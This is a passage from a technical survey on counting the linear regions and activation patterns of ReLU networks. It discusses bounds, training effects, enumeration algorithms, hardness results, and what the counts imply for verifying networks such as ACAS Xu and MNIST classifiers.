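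The layers affect this calculation only through the constants. Hanin and Rolnick also give a heuristic reason why the true average, as well as the bound, should be about the same for deep and shallow networks. With He initialization, gradients have the same typical size in every layer, and in wide networks the gradients of different neurons in a layer are almost uncorrelated. Inside a region formed by the earlier layers, a new neuron's boundary therefore resembles a random hyperplane whose distribution does not depend on the layer. Each neuron should then add about as many regions as it would in the first layer, giving an average of about N^d/d! regions over the whole input space.

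For 300 neurons and five inputs, the average is about 2.0 × 10^10, compared with the worst-case bound of 1.8 × 10^38 for six layers of 50. One-layer networks in general position all have the same number of regions, but the number varies among random deep networks. The average still implies that at most 1% of random networks can have more than 100 times that many regions.

For one input, the result of Kogan and colleagues confirms the N^d/d! estimate in the wide limit. Montens (2026), in *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, a master's thesis at Louvain, presents a proof for any number of inputs, with the formula

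2 · [C(N - 1, 0) + C(N - 1, 1) + … + C(N - 1, d)].

This is wrong even for one layer. Two neurons with one input divide the line into three intervals, but the formula gives four. The thesis treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the boundaries into hyperplanes through the origin of a (d + 1)-dimensional space. It then counts all the cones they form, including those that contain no point where the extra input is 1. The formula overcounts by C(N - 1, d), so for large N it gives about twice the correct one-layer count. For later layers, the thesis also relies on the combined weights approaching a normal distribution as the layers widen. The conjecture for two or more inputs therefore needs a different proof.

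### Counts during training

The theorem allows strong dependence among the weights, so it can formally apply to trained networks. But the constants may then be much larger, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that there is no a priori reason for them to stay bounded during training. They therefore counted regions directly. Their algorithm adds neurons one by one, starting with the first layer, and keeps a list of the current regions. A new neuron cuts a region in two if the neuron's pre-activation is positive at one corner of the region and negative at another.

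In the first experiment, networks of several shapes learned to classify MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each count covered an infinite plane through the origin and two random training images, and the results are averages over five planes per network and ten training runs. The counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. They fell slightly at first, then recovered, and had changed little overall after 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

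Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a harder task leads to more regions by replacing some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorize. In networks with three layers of 32 neurons, the average number of regions along a line through the origin and a random image stayed near the number of neurons, 96. It was only slightly higher for networks that had memorized more labels.

In another test, networks of the same shape spent 2,000 epochs memorizing random labels for random points in the plane. These networks have two inputs, so the plane is their entire input space. The predicted starting count is 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose with the amount of memorization, except at the hardest level, where training essentially failed. With 5,000 points, no learning rate tested raised the count above a small multiple of its starting value. By comparison, the improved folding construction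 shows that some network of this shape has at least 44 million linear regions.

The scale of the initial weights also made little difference. Multiplying every bias by c stretches the arrangement of regions by exactly a factor of c, which changes their density but not their total number. Setting every bias to zero leaves no finite C_bias, so the theorem no longer applies. Hanin and Rolnick proved separately that zero biases cannot increase the total number of regions, all of which are then cones with their tips at the origin.

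The MNIST results give little information about the full 784-dimensional input space, because lines and planes can miss almost all of its regions. When 96 neurons each depend on a different input coordinate, all 2^96 patterns occur, but a plane meets at most 4,657 of the regions, which is the arrangement formula's value for 96 lines. A count near N²/2 on a plane therefore doesn't show whether the total is small or enormous.

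Montens's measurements avoid this problem because they cover the full input space of small trained networks. For networks with two inputs and up to about 50 neurons, trained to separate two interlocking half-moons, the number of regions grew as N^1.98 to N^2.15, depending on the number of layers (one to five). For networks with four inputs, trained on measurements of iris flowers, the exponents were 4.21 to 4.36 for one to three layers. Both results are close to N^d.

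The absolute numbers are less reliable as pattern counts. For four inputs and one layer of 22 neurons, the fitted curve gives more than 11,000 regions, but the arrangement formula allows at most 9,109. The decision trees in the thesis can also split a region by predicted label, which may explain the difference.

### When depth lowers the average

The heuristic for equal averages assumes wide layers. Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, tested narrow ones, using networks with ten neurons, seven inputs, and weights and biases drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. The table shows the average number of linear regions in 5,000 random networks of each shape, and in networks of the same shape that reached at least 90% accuracy in classifying points on two intertwined spirals. The first row comes from the arrangement formula.

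| Layer widths | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 968 | not tested |
| 8, 2 | 647.7 | 563.8 |
| 7, 3 | 616.8 | 547.2 |
| 5, 5 | 297.3 | 268.3 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 181.7 | 224.6 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 108.6 | 122.8 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8.0 | 14.6 |

The deepest networks have about a hundredth as many regions as a single-layer network with the same number of neurons. One reason is that all the neurons in a narrow layer are often off at once. In a random network, both neurons of a two-neuron layer are off for a quarter of inputs on average, which makes every later layer constant. For a 50-neuron layer, the probability that all neurons are off is 2^-50. Training changed the average number of regions, but too little to close the gap between shallow and deep networks.

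Wang also proved bounds for particular network shapes. A network with at least five inputs and two layers of five neurons each has between about 276 and 307 linear regions on average, which agrees with the measured 297. A chain of n layers with one neuron each has at most 1 + 2·(3/4)^(n - 1) regions on average, so a long chain usually computes a constant.

These results are compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but they show that N^d/d! can be a large overestimate when layers are narrow and N is close to d. Wang counted linear regions, however, so the numbers of activation patterns may be higher.

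### How training moves the boundaries

The total can stay roughly constant while local counts change a lot, and a verifier works in one small part of the input space. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a network's local complexity as the average density of region boundaries near the data. The definition adds a little random noise to the biases so that the result does not depend on the exact position of any one boundary. At each input, a neuron contributes the length of its gradient multiplied by the probability density of its noisy bias at the value that would make it switch there. The theorem's two constants limit the same two factors, but local complexity averages over the data and excludes neurons that cannot affect the output.

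Their MNIST experiment used a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, 1,000 training images, and initial weights at twice the usual scale. Local complexity dropped late in training. The average slope of the output also fell, and the network became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Humayun and colleagues had earlier reported a similar late drop, in which regions moved away from the training data and towards the decision boundary.

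The theory explains parts of this behaviour. Patel and Montúfar show that local complexity changes little in shallow networks while the weights remain close to their initial values. For later training, they derive an upper bound on local complexity that falls as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) increases, under an assumption about how the size of the weights depends on that penalty. Networks trained with more weight decay did typically have lower local complexity. There is still no detailed account of how local complexity changes during training.

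Özkan and Hirsch measured where the boundaries go. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 features, and counted how many times neurons switched along straight segments between held-out cases. Before training, their formula predicted 47.14 switches between two malignant cases and 70.98 between cases of different classes. The measured averages were 46.49 and 70.60. They repeated the experiment over ten splits of the data, with five networks each, and compared the counts before and after training:

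| Segment between | Average change in switches |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | -24.1% |
| Two benign cases | -22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | -4.3% |

The first three changes had the same direction in all 50 networks. In networks with a third layer of 64 neurons, the later layers changed most. The number of switches between malignant cases fell by 7.7% in the first layer and by 48.5% in the third.

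A verification region usually surrounds a correctly classified input. Training may reduce the number of boundaries in the region if it lies well inside a class, or increase the number if it lies near the decision boundary. The evidence is indirect because the segments in the experiment join separate data points, whereas a verification box may extend only a short distance around one. With two or more inputs, the number of regions also depends on where the boundaries cross, as well as on how much boundary there is.

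## How are realized patterns counted, and what do the counts show for networks with few inputs?

Counts along lines and planes miss most of the regions in a space with many inputs. To find R, a program has to list every activation region in the box. Some algorithms pass the whole box through the network and cut it at each neuron's boundary. Others start in one activation region and move to its neighbours. In both, the work grows with R rather than with 2^N, which makes complete counts possible for small trained networks with up to about five inputs.

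### Cutting the box one neuron at a time

The cutting algorithm, which Hanin and Rolnick used for their counts during training, follows the order of the network:

1. Start with the box as the only region.
2. Take the next neuron. Its pre-activation is affine inside each current region. Find its minimum and maximum there.
3. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, the neuron's boundary passes through the region, so replace the region with its two pieces. Otherwise keep the region whole and record the neuron's phase.
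4. Repeat until no neurons are left.

In the small network from the first section, the cut at x1 = 0.5 gives two regions, the cut at x1 = -0.5 raises the count to three, and the cut at x2 = 0 raises it to six. The second-layer neuron that interval arithmetic wrongly left unstable is on in all six regions, so it doesn't split any of them.

Every region on the list contains at least one of the final regions, so the list never grows longer than R and the algorithm needs at most N·R tests. If the program stores each region as a set of inequalities, each test requires solving two linear programs. If it stores the corners, as Hanin and Rolnick's version does, comparing signs at the corners is enough, because an affine function on a bounded convex region reaches its maximum and minimum at corners.

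Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, pointed out that this repeats a lot of work. Neighbouring regions share edges, and because the network is continuous, a new boundary meets a shared edge at the same point in every region around it. Away from the sides of the box, an edge belongs to 2^(d-1) regions, so with five inputs the program computes each new corner 16 times. Berzins's algorithm stores only corners and edges. For each neuron, it evaluates the pre-activation at all corners and finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs. It places a new corner on each of them by linear interpolation and joins the new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face. The signs of all the neurons at each corner are enough to reconstruct the regions afterwards.

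On networks with two inputs, this was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, an exact region-cutting program developed for visualizing networks (Humayun, Balestriero and Balakrishnan, 2023). SplineCam can handle very large networks, but *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes its typical use as drawing a two-dimensional slice of the input space, and lists higher-dimensional slices as future work. Counting the patterns on such a slice gives only a lower bound on R for a box that contains the slice.

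Storing corners also takes much more memory as inputs are added, because a box with d inputs has 2^d corners before the first cut and the number of regions grows quickly. Berzins considers the edge method impractical for more than eight inputs, even for small networks.

### Moving from region to region

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from one input in the box and the pattern it produces. Each neuron contributes one inequality to that pattern's region, but most of these inequalities are redundant, meaning that the region would be the same without them. The others correspond to facets, the flat sides of the region. Crossing a facet leads to a neighbouring region in which that neuron has the opposite phase. For one hidden layer, the search works as follows:

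1. Put the starting pattern in a queue.
2. Take the first pattern out of the queue and flip the phase of one neuron at a time.
3. For each flipped pattern that the search has not checked before, solve a linear program to find out whether any input in the box satisfies all its inequalities. If one does, add the pattern to the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the small network, the search can start at x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5, where z1 is off and the other two neurons are on. Flipping any one of the three neurons there gives a realized pattern. From the region where all three neurons are on, flipping z2 gives one of the two patterns that no input produces, so the linear program has no solution. The search ends after seven linear programs, five of which find new regions, for a total of six regions including the starting one.

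The search finds every region. Suppose two realized patterns differ in K neurons, and flipping any single one of those neurons in the first pattern gives an unrealized pattern. Then the K corresponding inequalities are all redundant for the first region, so dropping them leaves it unchanged. But the set without those inequalities also contains the second region, which is a contradiction. So at least one of the K flips gives a realized pattern one step closer to the second, and repeating the argument gives a path between the two.

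Before the search begins, Xu and colleagues discard the neurons whose boundaries miss the box, a step they call pre-screening. The search then flips only the n remaining neurons, so for one hidden layer of N neurons the worst case falls from 2^N to 2^n patterns. The search usually checks far fewer than 2^n, because it tests only patterns one flip away from a realized one.

In a deeper network, flipping a first-layer neuron changes the affine functions of all later layers, so the inequalities for those layers no longer apply. Xu and colleagues therefore search the first layer's regions, then search the second layer separately inside each one, and continue layer by layer, repeating the pre-screening for each search. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, cross facets of any layer directly and recompute the inequalities on the other side. For almost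 all weights, exactly one neuron changes phase at a facet. To test whether an inequality defines a facet, they relax it slightly and check whether the region extends past its old boundary.

Finding a region's neighbours takes one linear program per neuron, or N·R in total for N neurons and R regions. Most of these programs find no neighbour. Gaines and Bi proved that for almost all weights, the average number of facets per region over the whole input space is at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, so on average at least 290 of the 300 linear programs per region find only redundant inequalities.

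For verification, the region-to-region search has the advantage of producing complete regions from the start, so a program can check the property in each one and stop at the first violation. The cutting algorithm produces no complete regions until it reaches the last layer. Serra and colleagues instead counted patterns by having an integer-programming solver list them, and they applied this method to image networks.

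### Why there is probably no fast general method

Both algorithms are slow when R is large, and a much faster general method for finding R is unlikely to exist. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems that includes finding how many assignments satisfy a logic formula.

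The proof uses an older result that counting the ways to direct a general graph's edges without creating a cycle is #P-complete. The graph is turned into a network with one input for each vertex and one neuron for each edge, where the neuron computes the difference between the inputs at the edge's two ends. The neuron's phase directs the edge from the larger input to the smaller. Inputs cannot keep decreasing all the way around a cycle, so the realized patterns are exactly the cycle-free ways to direct the edges, and counting patterns is at least as hard as counting those. For example, a triangle gives three neurons, with pre-activations x1 - x2, x2 - x3 and x1 - x3. Of the eight patterns, two would form a cycle, and the other six correspond to the six orderings of three numbers.

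The networks in this construction are unusual because the number of inputs grows with the size of the graph and the boundaries all pass through the origin. With a fixed number of inputs and one hidden layer, R grows no faster than n^d, and both algorithms finish in polynomial time. If the weights and biases were chosen at random, the boundaries would be in general position, and the arrangement formula would give the number of regions in the whole input space without a search. Counting the regions in a box would still require a search, because the formula doesn't identify which regions fall inside it.

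Stargalla and colleagues proved that for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to estimate the number of linear regions to within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1. Their proof turns a logic formula into a network that has at least 2^d + 1 linear regions if the formula has a solution and outputs zero everywhere if it doesn't. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-complete to decide whether a network has more than one linear region.

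These last two results do not carry over to activation patterns. A network that outputs zero everywhere has one linear region but can have a very large number of patterns. Deciding whether a network has more than one pattern over the whole input space is also trivial, because it does whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. So the theorems leave open how hard it is to estimate R for a deep network. For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues know of no efficient method that guarantees a reasonable estimate, and no proof that one is impossible.

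They also show that R can be computed with little memory. A program can go through all 2^N patterns one by one, use linear programs to check whether each is realized, and count those that are. It stores only the current pattern and the count, but it takes exponential time even if R is small. For a given network size, the region-to-region search takes time proportional to R, but it has to store every pattern it has visited.

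### Counts for two inputs

Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons to separate two classes of points. The 20 neurons have 1,048,576 (2^20) conceivable patterns, and the formula gives a maximum of 211 regions in the whole plane. The neurons' 20 lines divide the square from -1 to 1 in each input into 91 regions, and a smaller box inside the square overlaps only eight of these. A second network, with layers of ten and five neurons, has 32,768 conceivable patterns. Its first layer divides the square into 20 regions, and its second layer raises the number to 41. The second layer adds only about one region for each existing one because many of its boundaries do not cross a given first-layer region.

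Berzins's main two-input example is a larger network, with two layers of 50 neurons, trained to output zero along the outline of a rabbit. The paper gives the number of corners and edges after each layer. By Euler's formula for planar graphs, the number of regions is the number of edges minus the number of corners plus one.

| After | Corners | Edges | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 399 | 757 | 359 |
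| Second hidden layer | 1,240 | 2,424 | 1,185 |
| Output | 1,316 | 2,576 | 1,261 |

The network therefore realizes 1,185 patterns in the domain, while 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. But comparing with 2^N exaggerates the gap, because some neurons never switch in the domain. If the domain is a square, the first row fits only one arrangement, in which 37 of the 50 first-layer lines cross the square and meet each other at 321 points inside it. The other 13 neurons are stable, so n is 37 for the first layer alone. That layer realizes 359 patterns, while 2^37 is about 1.4 × 10^11. Removing the stable neurons therefore leaves most of the gap.

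As the last row shows, the outline of the rabbit, where the output changes sign, cuts only 76 of the 1,185 regions. Within each of the other 1,109, the output keeps the same sign. When only the outline is needed, Berzins saves work by discarding an edge as soon as its two ends have the same signs for all remaining neurons. This leaves 76 edges after the second layer instead of 2,424.

### Counts for four and five inputs

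Gaines and Bi trained networks to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region in the input space. For almost all weights, no box can contain more patterns than the total number of regions. The table shows the average counts for networks with 16 neurons per layer, next to the arrangement formula's value for the same number of neurons in a single layer.

| Layers | N | Four inputs: counted | Four inputs: single layer | Five inputs: counted | Five inputs: single layer | 2^N |
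|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,884.87 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 48 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1,780,000 | 1,925,357 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 64 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The trained networks with four layers and five inputs realize about one in every 3.6 trillion conceivable patterns. The counts are within one standard deviation of the single-layer values in every row except the last, where the five-input networks have about 40% fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick argued heuristically that depth should hardly change the average for random weights, and these counts for trained networks agree fairly well with that. The argument fails when the layers are narrow. In Wang's experiments, networks with four inputs and four layers of four neurons had 448 regions on average, compared with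 2,517 for a single layer of 16.

The first row also tests the program, because the single-layer value is exact there. The average was 6,884.87 instead of 6,885, which suggests that a few searches missed a region, probably through rounding errors. The error is too small to matter here, but a verifier that relied on the list would have left part of the input space unchecked.

These networks are near the method's limit. It solves one linear program per neuron in each region, so a network with 64 neurons and 5 million regions takes about 320 million of them. Gaines and Bi also tried a 128-neuron network that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs, and stopped after 8 million regions. If its total is near the single-layer value of 1.5 × 10^12, they had covered about five regions in a million.

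### The ACAS Xu networks

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but its 300 neurons make a full count impractical. Listing as many regions as the single-layer value, 2.0 × 10^10, would take about 6 × 10^12 linear programs. The safety properties, however, apply only to particular input boxes. Xu and colleagues checked properties II, III and IV from Katz and colleagues' original list on all 45 networks. In each region they solved a small set of linear programs to see whether the property could fail there, and stopped at the first failure.

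| Property | Regions visited before finding a violation |
|---|---|
| II | 10,000 were enough for most of the violating networks |
| III | 1 for every violating network |
| IV | 1 for every violating network |

Ten thousand regions is about one two-millionth of the single-layer value and a negligible fraction of 2^300. But the search stopped at these counts, so they are only lower bounds on R, and a search that ends after one region gives almost no information about how many others the box contains.

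The networks that satisfy a property are more informative, because the search must visit every region in the box to confirm the property, so the number visited is R. Xu and colleagues plot this number for each network, along with the verdict and the running time in seconds. Their program was written in Python with a general-purpose solver and may solve hundreds of linear programs per region, so a thousandth of a second per region would be very fast. Even at that speed, 2.0 × 10^10 regions would take about 230 days. R in those boxes is therefore almost certainly far below the arrangement number, although depth could in principle put it far above.

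## Does the gap hold for images and other inputs with hundreds of dimensions?

The ACAS Xu boxes have five dimensions. A box around a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784, and a network may have only a few hundred unstable neurons in that box. When there are fewer unstable neurons than inputs, both the arrangement formula and Hanin and Rolnick's average-case bound allow all 2^n patterns, so neither gives a reason to expect a gap. Hanin and Rolnick's more detailed bound for small boxes is even weaker because it includes a factor of 2^d, which is 2^784 here.

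Guarantees for region-listing algorithms have the same problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of width w, listing regions settles a property in time proportional to w^(Ld) times a polynomial. With 784 inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, w^(Ld) is about 10^2040, while there are only 2^40, or about 10^12, patterns to try. Whether images show a gap therefore depends on the particular weights and region, and the few published measurements leave the question largely open.

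### When one layer realizes every pattern

If n first-layer neurons are unstable, their pre-activations for a given input form a point in n-dimensional space. The signs of the coordinates divide that space into 2^n orthants (quadrants when n = 2), one for each activation pattern, with zero counting as off. The points from all inputs in the box form the box's image. R is the number of orthants that the image meets, so R equals 2^n exactly when the image meets every orthant.

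For one layer, it is easy to test whether the region contains every activation pattern. The pre-activations are affine in the input, so the set of pre-activation vectors is convex, and a convex set that meets every orthant must contain the origin. If the origin were outside the set, some weighted sum c1z1 + … + cnzn would be positive everywhere in the set. But that sum cannot be positive in the orthant where each zi is zero or has the opposite sign to ci. Conversely, if the origin is in the interior of the set, the set contains a small ball around it, and that ball meets every orthant.

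The origin corresponds to an input at which all n pre-activations are zero. So, apart from borderline cases, all 2^n patterns occur exactly when the n weight vectors are linearly independent (which requires n ≤ d) and all n boundaries meet inside the box. A single linear program can check whether they meet there.

Take two inputs between -1 and 1 and two neurons:

- z1 = x1 + 0.2·x2 - t
- z2 = x1 - 0.2·x2 + t

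Their boundaries cross at x1 = 0, x2 = 5t. When t = 0, they cross at the centre of the box, and all four patterns occur. When t = 0.5, they cross at x2 = 2.5, outside the box. Both neurons are still unstable, since z1 ranges from -1.7 to 0.7 and z2 from -0.7 to 1.7. But z1 can be on while z2 is off only if z1 is larger than z2, which requires x2 > 2.5, so that pattern does not occur in the box, although it does elsewhere in the plane.

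Failing the test shows only that at least one pattern is missing. To learn more about the gap's size, we can apply the test to subsets of the neurons. Let k be the size of the largest subset that realizes all 2^k of its own patterns in the box. Then R is at least 2^k. The Sauer–Shelah lemma from combinatorics shows that R is also at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k). This is the arrangement formula with k in place of d, so a 784-dimensional region can have as few patterns as a two-dimensional one.

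For example, let the region be a Euclidean ball of radius r, and let 100 neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. Suppose every pre-activation is 0.6r away from zero at the centre. Any single neuron can switch, because the input can move by r along its weight vector. Switching m neurons together requires moving 0.6r in each of m perpendicular directions, a total distance of 0.6r·√m, which exceeds r when m is three or more. So each realized pattern differs from the centre's in at most two neurons, and R = 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. If the region is instead a box and each of 100 unstable neurons depends on a separate pixel, the region contains all 2^100 patterns.

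In a deeper network, R is still the number of orthants that the region's image meets, but the image is bent, so the origin test no longer works. A gap in the first layer still carries over to the whole network. If n1 of the n unstable neurons are in the first layer, each first-layer pattern can combine with at most 2^(n - n1) patterns of the other neurons. The fraction of the 2^n patterns that the whole network realizes is therefore at most the fraction of the 2^n1 patterns that the first layer realizes.

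Some sets of images also have far fewer dimensions than pixels. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) represents a set of images as a starting image plus variable multiples of fixed images. Its exact method splits the set at each ReLU, producing 2^N pieces in the worst case for a layer of N neurons. But a set with only three multipliers is three-dimensional, so 300 first-layer boundaries can cut it into at most 4,500,251 pieces.

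### Counts over the whole image space

Serra and colleagues produced the first exact counts for image networks. They trained networks on MNIST with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, ten networks for each split. They counted the patterns over the full 784-dimensional box of images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The integer program uses a big-M encoding, so each pattern corresponds to one setting of the binary variables. At a boundary, where a neuron's output is zero, its variable could be either 0 or 1, which might produce false patterns. The program therefore maximizes the smallest output among the neurons marked as on, and counts a setting only if that output can be positive. After finding the best solution, the solver keeps expanding the same branch-and-bound tree to collect the others. The median time ranged from half a second for layers of 1 and 21 neurons to nearly three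 days for layers of 19 and 3 neurons.

These counts appear to include the output layer. Serra and Ramalingam, who reused the networks, describe each one as two hidden layers plus ten output units, and plot the counts on a scale marked up to 2^25. The 22 hidden neurons can have at most 2^22 patterns, so the counts should probably be compared with 2^32, the limit for all 32 units. For hidden layers of 11 and 11, Serra and colleagues' upper bound is about 1.7 × 10^9, or 39% of 2^32. A count of 2^25, about 34 million, would be about 1/50 of that bound and 1/128 of 2^32.

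That gap is real, but it may not exist for the hidden neurons alone, which are the ones a verifier branches on. Each hidden pattern can combine with up to 2^10 output patterns, so a total of 2^25 could come from as few as 2^15 hidden patterns, or from nearly all of the 2,449,868 (58% of 2^22) that the bound allows for two layers of 11 neurons.

Stable neurons explain little of the gap between the bounds and the exact counts. Serra and Ramalingam's refined bound, which excludes these neurons, closed at most 2% of the gap between the older bound and the exact count when both hidden layers had at least six neurons. It closed 73% and 98% of the gap in the two cases where one hidden layer had a single neuron.

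Serra and Ramalingam also estimated the counts by hashing, which avoids listing every pattern. They added random parity constraints to the integer program. Each constraint requires an odd number of a few chosen neurons to be on, which removes about half of the patterns, so the number of constraints needed to remove them all indicates how many there were. If the program still has a solution after r constraints in clearly more than half of the runs, R is probably greater than 2^(r - 1). They made enough runs for 99.5% confidence in the best case, which is 28 runs by their formula, and reported the largest lower bound with at least 95% confidence.

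For networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting and gave results of similar size. But it gives only lower bounds on R, so it can show that a network has many patterns but not that it has few. The underlying scheme gives upper bounds only if each constraint involves half of the variables. With 32 variables, each constraint would involve 16 of them and take 32,768 inequalities to write. Serra and Ramalingam used constraints with two to five variables.

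### Counts around a single image

A verifier usually checks only a small region around one image. Limiting the change in each pixel makes the region a box, and limiting the Euclidean distance from the image makes it a ball.

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which finds the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's label changes. GeoCert starts in the activation region that contains the image and computes the distance from the image to each of the region's facets. It then repeatedly crosses the nearest uncrossed facet and adds the new region's facets to its list. The search ends when the nearest facet on the list lies on the decision boundary. When it orders facets by distance alone, GeoCert must visit every activation region closer to the image than the nearest label change.

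Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. For 128 images and a network with 40 hidden neurons, the search took four seconds on average, and the label first changed when pixels moved by 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, trained with a different penalty, five minutes per image was not enough. Jordan and colleagues reported times and distances for these searches, but not the number of regions.

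A later method, LayerCert, makes it possible to bound those numbers. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) introduced it in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*. LayerCert searches layer by layer, much like the method of Xu and colleagues. Its basic version visits the same complete regions as GeoCert but solves fewer optimization problems. Lim and colleagues report the average number of problems solved for 100 images of ones and sevens. Each complete region except the starting one can be traced to a different distance problem, so the number of regions visited is at most the number of problems plus one.

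The table gives this upper bound for seven of the 12 networks. Each search covered the region out to the nearest label change, or to a limit of 0.3 for the box and 3 for the round ball. A search that ran out of time would count as 1,800 seconds, making the average over 100 images at least 18 seconds. The table includes only cases with an average below 18 seconds, so every search in them must have finished.

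| Hidden layers | N | Regions per image, box | Regions per image, round ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 40 | at most 228.7 | at most 37.4 |
| 30, 30 | 60 | at most 46.9 | at most 17.0 |
| 10, 50, 10 | 70 | at most 29.4 | at most 16.3 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | at most 112.8 | at most 28.9 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | at most 13.1 | at most 8.5 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 150 | may be incomplete | at most 113.1 |
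| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 | may be incomplete | at most 51.1 |

These regions have the full 784 dimensions, and the averages are tiny compared with 2^N, which is about 10^12 even for the smallest network. But they should be compared with 2^n, and Lim and colleagues do not report n, the number of unstable neurons. If a box had eight unstable neurons, 2^n would be 256, and 229 regions would be almost all of them. Plausibly, few neurons were unstable, because the training followed Jordan and colleagues in penalizing the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. Telling ones from sevens is also an easy task, and the larger networks ran into the time limit.

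Other local measurements do not settle the comparison either. Zhu and colleagues tracked their upper bound around data points during training, but that bound is a version of 2^n. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counted the different regions along chosen directions from each of 1,000 test points, up to a distance of 0.2, which gives at best a lower bound on R. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) considers a full count intractable and instead counts the different regions that contain the data points, which does not measure the number of regions around any one of them.

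Recent work on verifying image networks still uses the number of unstable neurons to measure difficulty. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) saves time by analysing several images' balls together, and it groups images with similar activation patterns. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, it must be unstable in any region that contains both. Grouping similar images therefore helps keep the number of unstable neurons, n, small, but it does not measure how many of the 2^n patterns occur.

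*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) repeats the observation that networks usually have far fewer activation patterns than the theoretical maximum, but this concerns the whole input space, not a small region around an image. No count of all the patterns in a full-dimensional perturbation ball appears to have been published between 2023 and 2026, so the claim that R is far below 2^n is untested on the image problems verifiers are usually run on. It would be straightforward to check for networks as small as those of Lim and colleagues, because a search like theirs can count the regions and any bounding method gives the number of unstable neurons in the same ball.

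## Why do unstable neurons not switch independently of one another?

The number of activation patterns in the region, R, equals 2^n for n unstable neurons only if fixing one neuron's phase always leaves both phases possible for every other neuron. Loose bounds make some neurons look unstable when they never switch, which makes n too large but does not affect R. Even when n is exact, R stays below 2^n because some boundaries cross the box without meeting inside it, some neurons have almost the same boundary, and the phase of an early neuron can determine the phase of a later one. These three causes need a different remedy from loose bounds.

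### Neurons that only look unstable

The first section described one such neuron. For another, take one input x between -1 and 1, two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron:

- z1 = x
- z2 = -x - 0.2
- z3 = 1.2 - max(0, z1) - max(0, z2)

Interval arithmetic bounds max(0, z1) between 0 and 1 and max(0, z2) between 0 and 0.8, which gives bounds of -0.6 and 1.2 for z3. All three neurons therefore count as unstable, so n is 3 and 2^n is 8. But the first two neurons' outputs are never positive together, because z1 is positive only when x is above 0 and z2 only when x is below -0.2. Their sum never exceeds 1, so z3 never falls below 0.2 and the third neuron is always on. Exact bounds would lower n to 2, but R would still be 3.

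Linear programming can often tighten such bounds. Plate and colleagues minimise and maximise each pre-activation over the relaxation of the earlier layers, which accounts for some of the links between neurons. With the triangle relaxation, this method gives the exact range for z3, 0.2 to 1.2.

A trial split can also show that z3 is always on. If z1 is on, x lies between 0 and 1, z2 is off, and z3 lies between 0.2 and 1.2. If z1 is off, z3 lies between 0.4 and 1.2. One of the two cases always holds, so z3 is at least 0.2 everywhere. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* proves that this inference is valid in general and uses it in Marabou, a CPU-based verifier. The paper does not use it in α,β-CROWN, where tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen another's. Looser bounds are still valid, however, so the verifier might miss a fixed phase but would not wrongly report one.

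Neither method corrects every neuron. Determining whether a deep neuron can actually switch is itself a verification problem, with the neuron's pre-activation in place of the network's output, so finding the exact n can be as hard as the original problem.

### Boundaries that do not meet inside the box

Take the square in which x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1, and four neurons that each switch on near a different corner:

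- z1 = x1 + x2 - 1.5
- z2 = x1 - x2 - 1.5
- z3 = -x1 + x2 - 1.5
- z4 = -x1 - x2 - 1.5

Each pre-activation's exact range is -3.5 to 0.5, so a better bounding method could not lower n. But no input is near two corners at once, so at most one neuron is on for any input, and R is 5 instead of 16.

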